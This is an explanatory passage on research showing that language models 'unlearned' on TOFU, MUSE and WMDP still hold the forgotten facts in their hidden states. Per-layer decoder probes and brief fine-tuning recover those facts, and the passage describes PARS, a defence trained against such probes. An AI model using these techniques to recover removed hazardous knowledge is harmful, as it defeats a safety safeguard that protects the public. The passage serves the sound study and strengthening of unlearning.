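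#### Reading the hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of the unlearned models. Each probe was a copy of the model's own decoder. They trained it on some of the questions to write the forgotten answers directly from that layer's hidden states, and tested it on others. The benchmarks were TOFU (facts about invented authors), MUSE (news and books) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge).

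One question from the news articles was when the comedian Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, and the correct answer was 2005. After unlearning, a model based on LLaMA2-7B answered 2004, 2001 or 2000, depending on which of three methods was used. Probes on layer 28 recovered 2005 in all three cases. The researchers also report that substantial sensitive information remained readable in several layers across all three benchmarks, which is stronger evidence than a single year that could be a lucky guess.

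The unlearning method RMU also appeared robust in earlier tests, which used linear probes and multiple-choice questions. Probes that could write free-form answers recovered much more information. A multiple-choice test can miss this information because the model may rank a few options wrongly even when its hidden states still contain enough to write out the answer.

The researchers then developed PARS, which trains the model against probes on several layers at once. In the stag-party example, neither the model nor the probe produced the right year. On TOFU, PARS got a perfect forgetting score on a measure of whether the model's answers imply the forgotten facts. It also reduced leakage across 64 sampled answers by 82.7%. As with other adversarial methods, a different probe might still recover the facts.

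Fine-tuning provides another test, because a model that still holds the information may relearn it quickly. On the news benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten text. Verbatim recall was then 61% lower with PARS than with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, but recall of the facts was only 19% lower.
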